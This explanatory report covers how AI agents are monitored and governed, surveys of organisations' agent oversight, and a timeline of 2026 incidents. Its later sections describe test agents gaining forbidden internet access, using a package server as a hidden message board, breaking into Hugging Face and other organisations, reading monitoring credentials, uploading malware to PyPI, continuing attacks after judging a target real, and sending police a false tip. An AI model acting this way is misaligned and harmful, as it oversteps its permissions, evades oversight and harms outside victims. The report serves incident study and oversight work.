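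In response, NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which would include a wrong refund with no attacker behind it. NIST will also consider whether its log-management guide, SP 800-92, needs new material on telemetry and forensic evidence. The road map sets no deadlines.

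The log-management guide has had no meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. In May 2026 the White House's budget office set newer rules, which bind only federal agencies. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. The 2021 rules required twelve months searchable and a further eighteen in cheaper storage. Those rules left more logs for an investigator who learns of a fault late, but they cost more to follow.

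### Standards and lists

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a company, an accredited auditor checks that it has a policy, has assessed its risks, has assigned responsibilities and reviews its own work. The standard's Annex A controls include monitoring AI systems in operation, keeping event logs at least while a system is in use, and communicating incidents. The company decides what the logs contain, and it can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The retailer could probably be certified with traces that contain only names and timings if it documented its reasons.

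AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents and so has an interest in the standard's success. Its controls include activity logs, limits on tool calls and plans for handling failures. It also requires outside testers to attack the agent regularly, so an auditor can examine test results as well as policies. For the refund agent, a tester might try to obtain a refund larger than the price paid. If the attempt failed, that would be evidence that the limit held on the day of the test.

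OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It lists risks, and nobody can be certified against it. The ten are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. An auditor could turn each into a test. For hijacked goals, they could hide an instruction in a test email and check whether it changes the refund. For abused identities, they could check whether the refund agent has its own account or uses a clerk's.

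Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. An auditor could ask for the agent's list of tools and permissions, the actions that need a person's approval, the results of tests before launch, and evidence that someone monitors the agent afterwards. Organisations decide for themselves which actions are serious enough to need approval, so an auditor could check that the retailer had set a limit for refunds but would have little basis for saying that £200 was too high.

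| Instrument | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Logging and monitoring | Response and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept at least six months; deployers monitor use | Suspend use if there is a risk; report serious incidents within 15 days, sooner for the gravest |
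| Key practices of October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | No | Several layers, including reasoning; tamper-resistant logs; tested monitors | Automatic shutdown; notice to victims; voluntary reports to NIST and NSA |
| US budget office's logging rules | Federal agencies | Yes | Logs searchable for six months, retrievable for twelve | Logs must support investigations |
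| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Only by choice or contract | Monitoring and event logs; the organisation sets the content | A process for communicating incidents |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that sell or run agents and adopt it | Only by choice or contract | Activity logs and regular outside tests | Plans for handling failures |
| OWASP's agentic list | Developers and security teams | No | Advice attached to each risk | Advice attached to each risk |
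| Singapore's agentic framework | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Tests before launch, monitoring afterwards | Human approval for significant actions |

The retailer in the running example could ignore every row of this table without breaking a law on AI, at least in the EU. It would still have to obey ordinary laws on payments, consumer protection and personal data.

### Are the general frameworks too vague?

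In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, the AIUC-1 Consortium, which supports the standard of that name, argues that general frameworks give security teams too little practical guidance. Its criticism concerns ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. Both call for committees and documentation, but neither covers validating tool-call parameters, logging prompt injections, or testing containment in systems with several agents.

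The texts mostly support this. NIST's framework calls for organisations to monitor AI systems in production and to have a way of deactivating them. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for event logs. Neither names any of the three controls, so a company could follow both documents carefully and still lack the first, parameter validation, which would include the price cap that stops the £400 refund.

The criticism comes from people promoting a competing standard, and they can't yet show that more specific standards prevent more incidents. Sanmi Koyejo co-founded an AI security company, and his Stanford laboratory contributed to the consortium's briefing. He told Help Net Security that no large study had compared the two approaches and that the field was too young for one.

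There is also a case for general wording, because ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a hospital's image classifier as well as a refund agent, and a list of controls for today's agents could date quickly. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that most of the organisations that responded to NIST wanted agent-specific additions to existing frameworks, and few wanted a new regime. In May, NIST (2026) discussed one such addition, which would give agents more emphasis in its planned Cyber AI Profile.

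Organisations that don't sell standards also see a gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) found that existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately address reasoning that nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. Its own framework adds observability and controllability as criteria for evaluating a system.

The October practices are more specific than either of the documents the consortium criticised. They cover network allowlists, canaries, rejected tool calls and tests of the monitors. They also advise operators to limit communication between agents and to test controls before relying on them, which partly covers the containment tests. But the practices are written for laboratories, and the companies that buy the laboratories' models have mostly the general frameworks.

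### Do the October practices forget the victims?

Ariel Parnes makes a related complaint about the October practices. He is chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells cloud security and incident-response services, so the organisations he thinks NIST has neglected are also his potential customers. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices serve the laboratories and omit both the identity layer and the organisations that a rogue agent harms. (The identity layer is the accounts, credentials and permissions that determine who or what is acting.)

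He is largely right about the audience, which the agencies state openly. CISA described the target as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA. The agencies could reply that they chose a narrow subject on purpose and that NIST plans broader guidance, but that reply is weaker because the plans have no dates.

The objection is partly right about identity. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include least privilege, credential management and revoking credentials that an agent has obtained. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But they don't list a distinct identity for each agent, which would let an investigator tell the refund agent from a clerk who shares its account. NIST published separate principles on that subject on 27 October, more than a month before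 Parnes's article appeared. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes them.

The practices do mention victims, so the complaint that victims are omitted goes too far if it means they are never mentioned. Under the practices, laboratories should give affected outsiders a way to report an incident. They should also notify the owners of compromised systems, including systems used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with those owners' response teams.

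All of this depends on the laboratory, however. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into the retailer's order database, the laboratory has to notice, work out whose database it was and decide to contact the retailer. Under voluntary practices it can decide not to, and until it makes contact, the retailer has only its own logs to rely on.

The retailer does have some guidance for that situation. The current SP 800-61, finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), is for every organisation's incident-response team (Nelson, 2026). It would help the retailer contain the break-in and restore the database. NIST plans to revise it but has not set a date. The revision would be a natural place for advice on recognising that an intruder is an AI agent and on what evidence to request from the agent's developer.

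## How ready are organisations, by their own account?

Most of the standards that apply to agents are voluntary, so organisations largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor their agents. Because outsiders can rarely inspect this monitoring, the evidence comes mostly from surveys in which organisations describe their own practice. Companies that sell monitoring or access controls paid for most of these surveys.

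The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells tools that discover agents and control their access. Token Security paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who analysed the answers. The Alliance had the same arrangement with Zenity for *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and with Aembit for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). Strata, which sells identity management, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

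*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey that the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) and Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) come from companies that sell observability software. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* summarises a report on AI security by Cisco, which owns Splunk. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is the latest annual survey by McKinsey, which sells advice.

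A dash in the table marks a topic without a comparable figure.

| Survey | Adoption | Visibility | Ownership | Enforcement | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security: 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 13% run agents fully autonomously | 68% highly confident; 82% found unknown agents in the past year | – | 11% automatically block actions beyond an agent's scope | 65% had one in the past year |
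| Cloud Security Alliance with Strata: published February 2026 | 40% in production, 31% in pilots or tests | 21% keep a real-time registry of agents | – | Static keys, passwords and shared accounts are the commonest ways to log agents in | – |
| Baron, with Aembit: 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 67% use agents to automate tasks | 32% can "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's | Security 28%, developers 21%, IT 19%, no clear owner 9% | 32% run checks at the moment of a sensitive action | – |
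| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity: 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 43% say most employees use agents regularly | 54% have between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents | 15% have a defined owner for over three-quarters of their agents | – | 47% had a security incident in the past year |
| EMA with Cequence: 202 IT and security leaders, 2026 | 46% scaling across departments | 47% lack a reliable inventory | – | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 65% saw an out-of-scope action |
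| Splunk: 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, October 2026 | – | 58% can monitor effectively for hallucinations | 38% have no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI | – | – |
| Dynatrace: 919 senior leaders, November and December 2025 | 50% in production for limited uses, 23% enterprise-wide | 52% use logging, metrics and tracing tools | – | People verify 69% of agents' decisions | – |
| Cisco, 2026 | Most planned to deploy agents | – | – | 29% prepared to secure them | – |
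| Tinkoff and colleagues at McKinsey: 1,719 respondents, May and June 2026 | 40% of large organisations scaling agents, 22% of smaller ones | – | – | – | – |

The adoption figures depend heavily on whom each survey asked. EMA accepted only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and Dynatrace surveyed leaders who already worked on agent projects, so neither result describes companies in general. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries and from companies of all sizes. Only 12% of them were scaling agents in IT, the function where scaling was most common, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them in meaningful production beyond chatbots with a few agent-like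 features.

Answers can conflict even within one survey. In Baron's, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents, but only 15% said it had none in production. The second figure should be at least as large as the first, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

### Confidence and practice

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. Yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. At least half of all respondents must therefore have both reported high confidence and discovered an unknown agent.

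The Alliance calls this a contradiction and says in its headline that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents". The figure is the share of enterprises that reported finding previously unknown agents. Once the retailer's security team finds the marketing department's credit-issuing agent, that agent is no longer unknown. A team that has just bought a scanner and found three shadow agents might have good reason to feel more confident. High confidence is harder to defend in organisations that keep finding new agents, since their lists evidently keep going out of date. Respondents couldn't have known how many agents remained undiscovered.

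The level of confidence also varies enormously with the question:

- 94% of EMA's respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.
- 68% in the Token Security survey were highly confident in their visibility.
- 18% in the Strata survey were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents.
- 17% in Baron's survey were very confident that their agents had clear identities and suitably limited access.
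- 16% in the Zenity survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

The figures differ partly because they count different levels of confidence. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, and Baron's 17% would rise to 57% if it included the moderately confident.

EMA's 94% is more troubling because only 32.7% of the same organisations give agents least-privilege access. According to Cequence, the others rely on broad standing permissions that they review periodically, rarely or never. Those permissions may be correct, but a company that hasn't reviewed them recently has little basis for confidence in them.

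Baron's respondents seem to disagree with EMA's. In her survey, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need. People may recognise the problem in agents generally but not in their own. The format may also have contributed to the difference, since Baron's respondents were reacting to a statement, and people tend to agree with statements they are given.

Dynatrace's report gives 69% both as the share of agents' decisions that a person verifies and as the share of respondents whose organisations verify decisions. But when Dynatrace asked how organisations validate agents' work, only 47% of respondents chose human review of outputs. If fewer than half of organisations review outputs, people could hardly verify 69% of all decisions unless those organisations' agents make most of them. The 69% probably reflects respondents' impressions more than any measurement.

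### How quickly could they stop an agent?

EMA asked 202 organisations how they detect and contain out-of-scope actions by AI agents. About 32% said they could do so automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that another 8% would notice such actions at a scheduled review. Seven organisations usually first heard about them from a customer or partner.

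These answers come from nearly all respondents, including the third or so who knew of no out-of-scope action and so were guessing about a response they had never had to make. The question also combines detection with containment. A retailer that can cut off its agent two minutes after an alert might answer "within minutes", even if the alert would arrive two days after a bad refund.

Zenity's respondents gave similar answers, with 58% estimating that detection and response take five hours or longer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The refund agent would handle about 70 more requests in five hours.

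In the Token Security survey, 11% of organisations automatically block an action when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Requiring approval can also prevent harm because the action hasn't happened yet, so the 49% that block or require approval would stop the £400 refund at least temporarily. At the 24% that only log the action, the money would leave, and how soon someone found out from the record would depend on how often anyone checked it. The survey's full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), describes monitoring as largely periodic at 59% of organisations.

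Stopping an agent can also be clumsy. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations could disable the identity an agent uses, and 42% could shut down the computing environment it runs in. Manual intervention was the only option for 21%, and 7% had no clear way to withdraw access. The survey also found that 43% ran at least some agents through shared service accounts. If the refund agent shares an account with other programs, disabling it stops them all, which may make the person on duty hesitate.

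Many organisations say they would have difficulty investigating what an agent did. About 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 84% of respondents to the Strata survey doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access. Baron's respondents were more optimistic: 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it, though only 25% agreed strongly.

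### What counts as an incident?

EMA reports that 65% of enterprises have seen an agent act out of scope. TechInformed gives the wording as an action outside the agent's "intended scope or authorized access". The 65% combines the 29% of respondents (about 59 organisations) that reported a measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, with the 36% (about 72) that reported a near-miss they caught before it did material harm. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

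Suppose the refund agent tries to pay £400 for the lamp. If the payment goes through and the retailer finds out, the retailer belongs in the 29%. If a rule holds the payment and a clerk rejects it, the retailer belongs in the 36%, even though its controls worked. If the payment goes through and nobody notices, the retailer truthfully reports that it knows of no out-of-scope action. Including near-misses makes sense for estimating how often agents exceed their limits, but it makes the 65% a poor measure of harm or of failed controls.

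The 29% and 36% add up to the 65%, so both must be shares of everyone EMA asked. But SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* both present the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would mean that only 19% of all respondents had suffered an impact. The press release, as Global Security Mag carried it, is also easy to misread. It gives 65%, "including" the 29%, and then "another 36%", which a reader could add to the 65% to get 101%.

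Other surveys produce very different totals depending on what they count.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions with measurable impact | 29% | EMA with Cequence |
| Security incidents involving an agent in the past year | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity |
| Agents that exceeded their intended permissions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity |
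| Out-of-scope actions, including near-misses | 65% | EMA with Cequence |
| Agent-related incidents in the past year | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security |
| "Risky" agent behaviour | 80% | AIUC-1 Consortium's briefing, as Help Net Security reports |
| Any answer other than "never" on whether agents exceed their permissions | 92% | Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity |

Three of these figures come from the same 445 people. Zenity's chief executive used the highest when he described scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He apparently counted everyone except the 8% who answered that their agents never exceed their permissions. But 39% of respondents are in neither the 8% nor the 53%, and they may have answered "rarely" or "don't know", neither of which means that violations are routine.

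The two 65% figures don't confirm each other, because the surveys found different levels of impact. In the Token Security survey, no respondent reported zero material business impact. The Paypers explains that 61% of the organisations with incidents had data exposed, or about 40% of the whole sample. In EMA's survey, only 29% had any measurable impact. EMA questioned only larger organisations, and Token Security's respondents may have used a looser definition of "material". The share of organisations that agents have harmed is still very uncertain.

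Baron's summary contains a similar but smaller shift. In the survey, 32% of respondents said they could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, though some of them presumably chose a middling answer.

### What the surveys can't show

Survey respondents can report only the problems they have found. If two retailers each make 50 bad refunds a month, the one that reads every trace will find them, and the one that reads none may find nothing. A survey would then record the better-monitored retailer as the one with the problem. Almost half of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a month's record for an agent, yet only 1% were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope. Many of the organisations that knew of no such action probably had no way to detect one.

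The incident figures also count each company once, whether it runs one agent or 500, and whether it had a single wrong refund or a daily leak of customer data. They therefore don't measure how many incidents occur per agent. A rising percentage could mean that agents are becoming less reliable, that companies are running more of them, or that detection is improving.

Survey sponsors often sell products that address the problems their surveys report. Cequence's co-founder said of the weakness in EMA's results, "This is the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". A sponsor can benefit without falsifying anything, by influencing the questions and deciding which of three percentages goes in the headline. Respondents have interests too. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) drew on responses from about 500 organisations, given by people with direct responsibility for AI governance,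 risk or investment, or expertise in it. Many of them were therefore assessing their own work, and might flatter it or exaggerate the gaps to obtain a larger budget.

Dynatrace gives its survey's margin of error as 3.2 percentage points, and the equivalent for EMA's 202 respondents would be about seven points. Both figures assume a random sample, which is hard to obtain when people choose whether to answer, and neither accounts for bias in who responds.

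A better study would follow the same organisations for several years, using one definition of an incident and counting their agents. It could test whether organisations with automatic containment suffer less harm than those without. Koyejo, the Stanford researcher who told Help Net Security that no long-term comparison of incident rates exists, expects specific technical controls to work better than general frameworks. He compares them to multi-factor authentication, which he credits with reducing breaches in a way that broad policies had not. The comparison is plausible, but checking a login is a narrower task than controlling an agent that chooses its own actions. McKinsey's repeated survey shows that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but nobody has comparable data on how harm has changed.

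### The findings that recur

Some results recur in surveys from several sponsors, even though the questions are worded differently. These results tend to come from concrete questions, such as whether the organisation keeps a list of its agents, and they usually involve respondents admitting a weakness. For both reasons, they deserve more weight than the figures on confidence or incidents.

- **Incomplete inventories.** In the Strata survey, 21% of organisations had a real-time registry and 32% had a list that was not in real time, for a total of 53%. EMA's figures also leave 53% with a reliable inventory. The shadow agents that Token Security's and Zenity's respondents reported fit with this, and more than half of enterprises told Forrester that their agents were multiplying without proper control.
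- **Few checks at the moment of action.** About 34% of EMA's respondents check whether an agent is authorised when it tries to act. In Baron's survey, 32% run checks at that point on sensitive actions.
- **Slow responses.** Majorities in both the EMA and Zenity surveys reported a response that takes hours.
- **Divided ownership.** No team was responsible for agents' access at more than 28% of the organisations in Baron's survey. Splunk found that 38% had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% of its respondents told it that their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine.
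- **Agents that outlive their purpose.** Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. EMA found that organisations had paused or abandoned about 30% of agent pilots, and many of these still had working credentials.
- **Reliance on people.** Human approval or review was a safeguard for sensitive actions at 53% of the organisations in Baron's survey. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, and another 24% kept people involved in most tasks.

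Similar findings across these surveys are weaker evidence than they would be if unrelated researchers had run them. The Cloud Security Alliance ran four of the surveys, some people may have answered more than one, and nearly all the sponsors sell similar products. The surveys may therefore share a bias that more surveys of the same kind wouldn't remove.

Interviews with executives suggest one reason why inventories are incomplete. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report for which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commissioned interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still applied review procedures designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. AWS has an interest in quicker approvals because it profits when customers deploy more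 AI, but the explanation fits the large number of shadow agents that other surveys report.

### Research with no monitoring product to sell

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked engineers about the working agents they had built. The researchers, mostly at American universities, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. A version of the paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference uses the same data.

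The agents they describe are more tightly controlled than the vendors' surveys might suggest. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent could read its company's systems and write bug reports but couldn't change the systems. About half of the surveyed agents served the organisation's own employees, so mistakes were easier to catch and less damaging.

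People also did much of the checking. Among 31 respondents, 74% used human evaluation and 52% used a second model as a judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so people may not have been the main check everywhere. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. Some teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. The refund agent's clerk could work the same way and spend most of the day on doubtful cases.

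Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring in production. Feedback could be slow. A team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. The interviewed teams generally put correct output ahead of security and treated limits such as read-only access as their main protection.

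Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many respondents came from their professional networks, and the interviews covered deployments that had already reached real users. Some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the study's donors include Google, Amazon and other companies that sell AI. Any resulting bias would probably be towards showing that agents work, whereas security vendors have an interest in showing that they don't. The study therefore usefully supports the finding that organisations rely on people. But the ten-step limit may already be out of date, since Forrester describes agents in 2026 that run for hours or days.

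Neither kind of survey measures how well people check an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on programmers supervising a coding agent, separates perceived oversight, which is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, from effective oversight, which is whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Survey answers about confidence measure only perceived oversight. Organisations that report "human review" could also mean different activities. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) let developers define oversight for themselves, and their answers ranged from planning the work with an agent beforehand to watching it in real time.

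Buyers of agents also depend on what the makers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 items of information for each. It drew on public documents and correspondence with the makers and did not test the agents. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. The index found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Business platforms, the kind a retailer might use to build its refund agent, had more gaps than chat products.

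There were also gaps in monitoring and control. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions and visible reasoning, while 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents had no documented way to do so. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

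A company may have a test or a stop button without documenting it, so an empty entry doesn't prove that either is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An undocumented stop button is of limited use to a buyer, because the person on duty has to know where it is before the agent does something wrong.

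## How quickly have unauthorised agent actions been noticed?

Survey respondents can only estimate how quickly they would notice an agent exceeding its limits. The dates are known for several incidents in 2026, and in most of them the company running the agent took weeks or months to notice.

The table below covers five cases in which AI companies ran the agents themselves, for training, testing or other internal purposes. The dates in the first row come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The dates for the breaches by Claude models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its sequel, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The other two rows rely on statements by the companies, Australia's prime minister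 and Philadelphia's police, mostly as news outlets reported them.

"Detection" is when someone responsible at the AI company learned that something was wrong, and "understanding" is when they knew what had happened and to whom. "Not given" means these accounts contain no date.

| Case | First unauthorised action | First sign | Detection | Understanding | Notice to those affected | Who noticed first |
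|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 26 May (forbidden internet access); 11 July (Hugging Face's systems) | About 26 May | 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, about 11–13 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not given | Mid-August | Not given | 10 September | OpenAI |
| Claude models breach three organisations | April (the earliest) | During the runs, in the models' written reasoning | 23 July | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | Anthropic |
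| A Claude model breaches a fourth organisation | January | Not given | August | Not given | By 9 September | Anthropic |
| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | A spam filter flags it; date not given | 28 September | Not given | 7 October | Anthropic |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server for software packages, asking whether other agents had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have. Around then, an internal team saw message-board activity and some of the unauthorised internet access. OpenAI doesn't report what the team did about it.

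Agents obtained administrator rights on the package server on 26 June. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. They recognised that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

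The agents' traffic then knocked the server offline late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it down, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credentials and reported the flaw to the server's maker. Responders had come across the message board a week earlier, but the incident response leaders didn't yet know about it or understand why agents' messages to each other mattered. The leaders seem to have treated the outage as a software flaw and not addressed the agents' behaviour. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

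The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts caught the intrusion by correlating several signals that stood out from the daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places the detection earlier that week without giving the exact day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the end of the attack two days after detection. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* dates the last action that Hugging Face recovered to 13 July, so the Journal's version would put detection on Saturday, the day of the break-in. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably slowed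 its response.

Hugging Face used AI agents to read more than 17,000 logged events and work out what the intruder had done. This took hours, where the company would normally have expected days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then used an openly available model on its own machines. After the analysis, the company still didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

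OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual activity by accounts on the package server. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

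OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know they had broken into another company.

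Stopping the agents for good took longer. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every run of the model family that had done most of the damage, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

The test lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI also monitored its models' reasoning, but had focused more on staff using coding agents than on research runs like these.

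### Why the delays were so long

A company may be late to notice an unauthorised agent action because nobody recorded it, nobody examined the record, or someone misread the record. Better logging solves only the first of these problems.

| Case | First action to detection | Detection to notice | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days from the break-in; about 8 weeks from the first sign | 1 day | Examined but not understood |
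| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | Recorded but apparently not examined |
| Three breaches by Claude models | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 4 days | Recorded but not examined |
| Fourth breach | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | Recorded, but the first search missed it |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | Probably recorded but not examined |

The three breaches by Claude models are the clearest example of incidents that were recorded but went unnoticed because nobody had read the records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July, after going through 141,006 test runs. Nearly all of the delay in noticing the breaches came before the review began.

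Some of the transcripts contained fairly clear evidence. In each of four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. In another incident, an unreleased model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but Anthropic didn't learn of that until the July review either.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. After the removal, Anthropic still did not know that its model had written the software.

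The fourth breach shows that a search for past incidents can miss some of them. According to Anthropic, the July review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

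That result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small sample for testing a search's recall. The false police tip was more than seven weeks old when Anthropic published the result, and the company says the tip was discovered on 28 September. The tip may have been outside the transcripts searched or below the severity level Anthropic was reporting.

OpenAI found the Medicare case during a similar review. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI's statement, reports that the company was reviewing older training and test activity because of the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face's alert in July therefore led, directly or indirectly, to at least four of the later discoveries. The long intervals in the table may reflect when the companies decided to look more than how hard the incidents were to find.

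The slow response to the intrusion at Hugging Face had a different cause, since people at OpenAI examined the activity at least three times before 19 July. On 27 June they were looking at the right evidence. This is like a clerk who opens the alert about the refund agent's £400 refund, confirms that the agent issued it, and closes the alert because issuing refunds is the agent's job. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

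A lack of records isn't clearly to blame in any of the five cases, but that is almost inevitable because the companies found most of them by rereading old transcripts. A retailer whose traces contain only names and timings would have no transcripts to reread, and might never learn that it had a case.

### From discovery to notice

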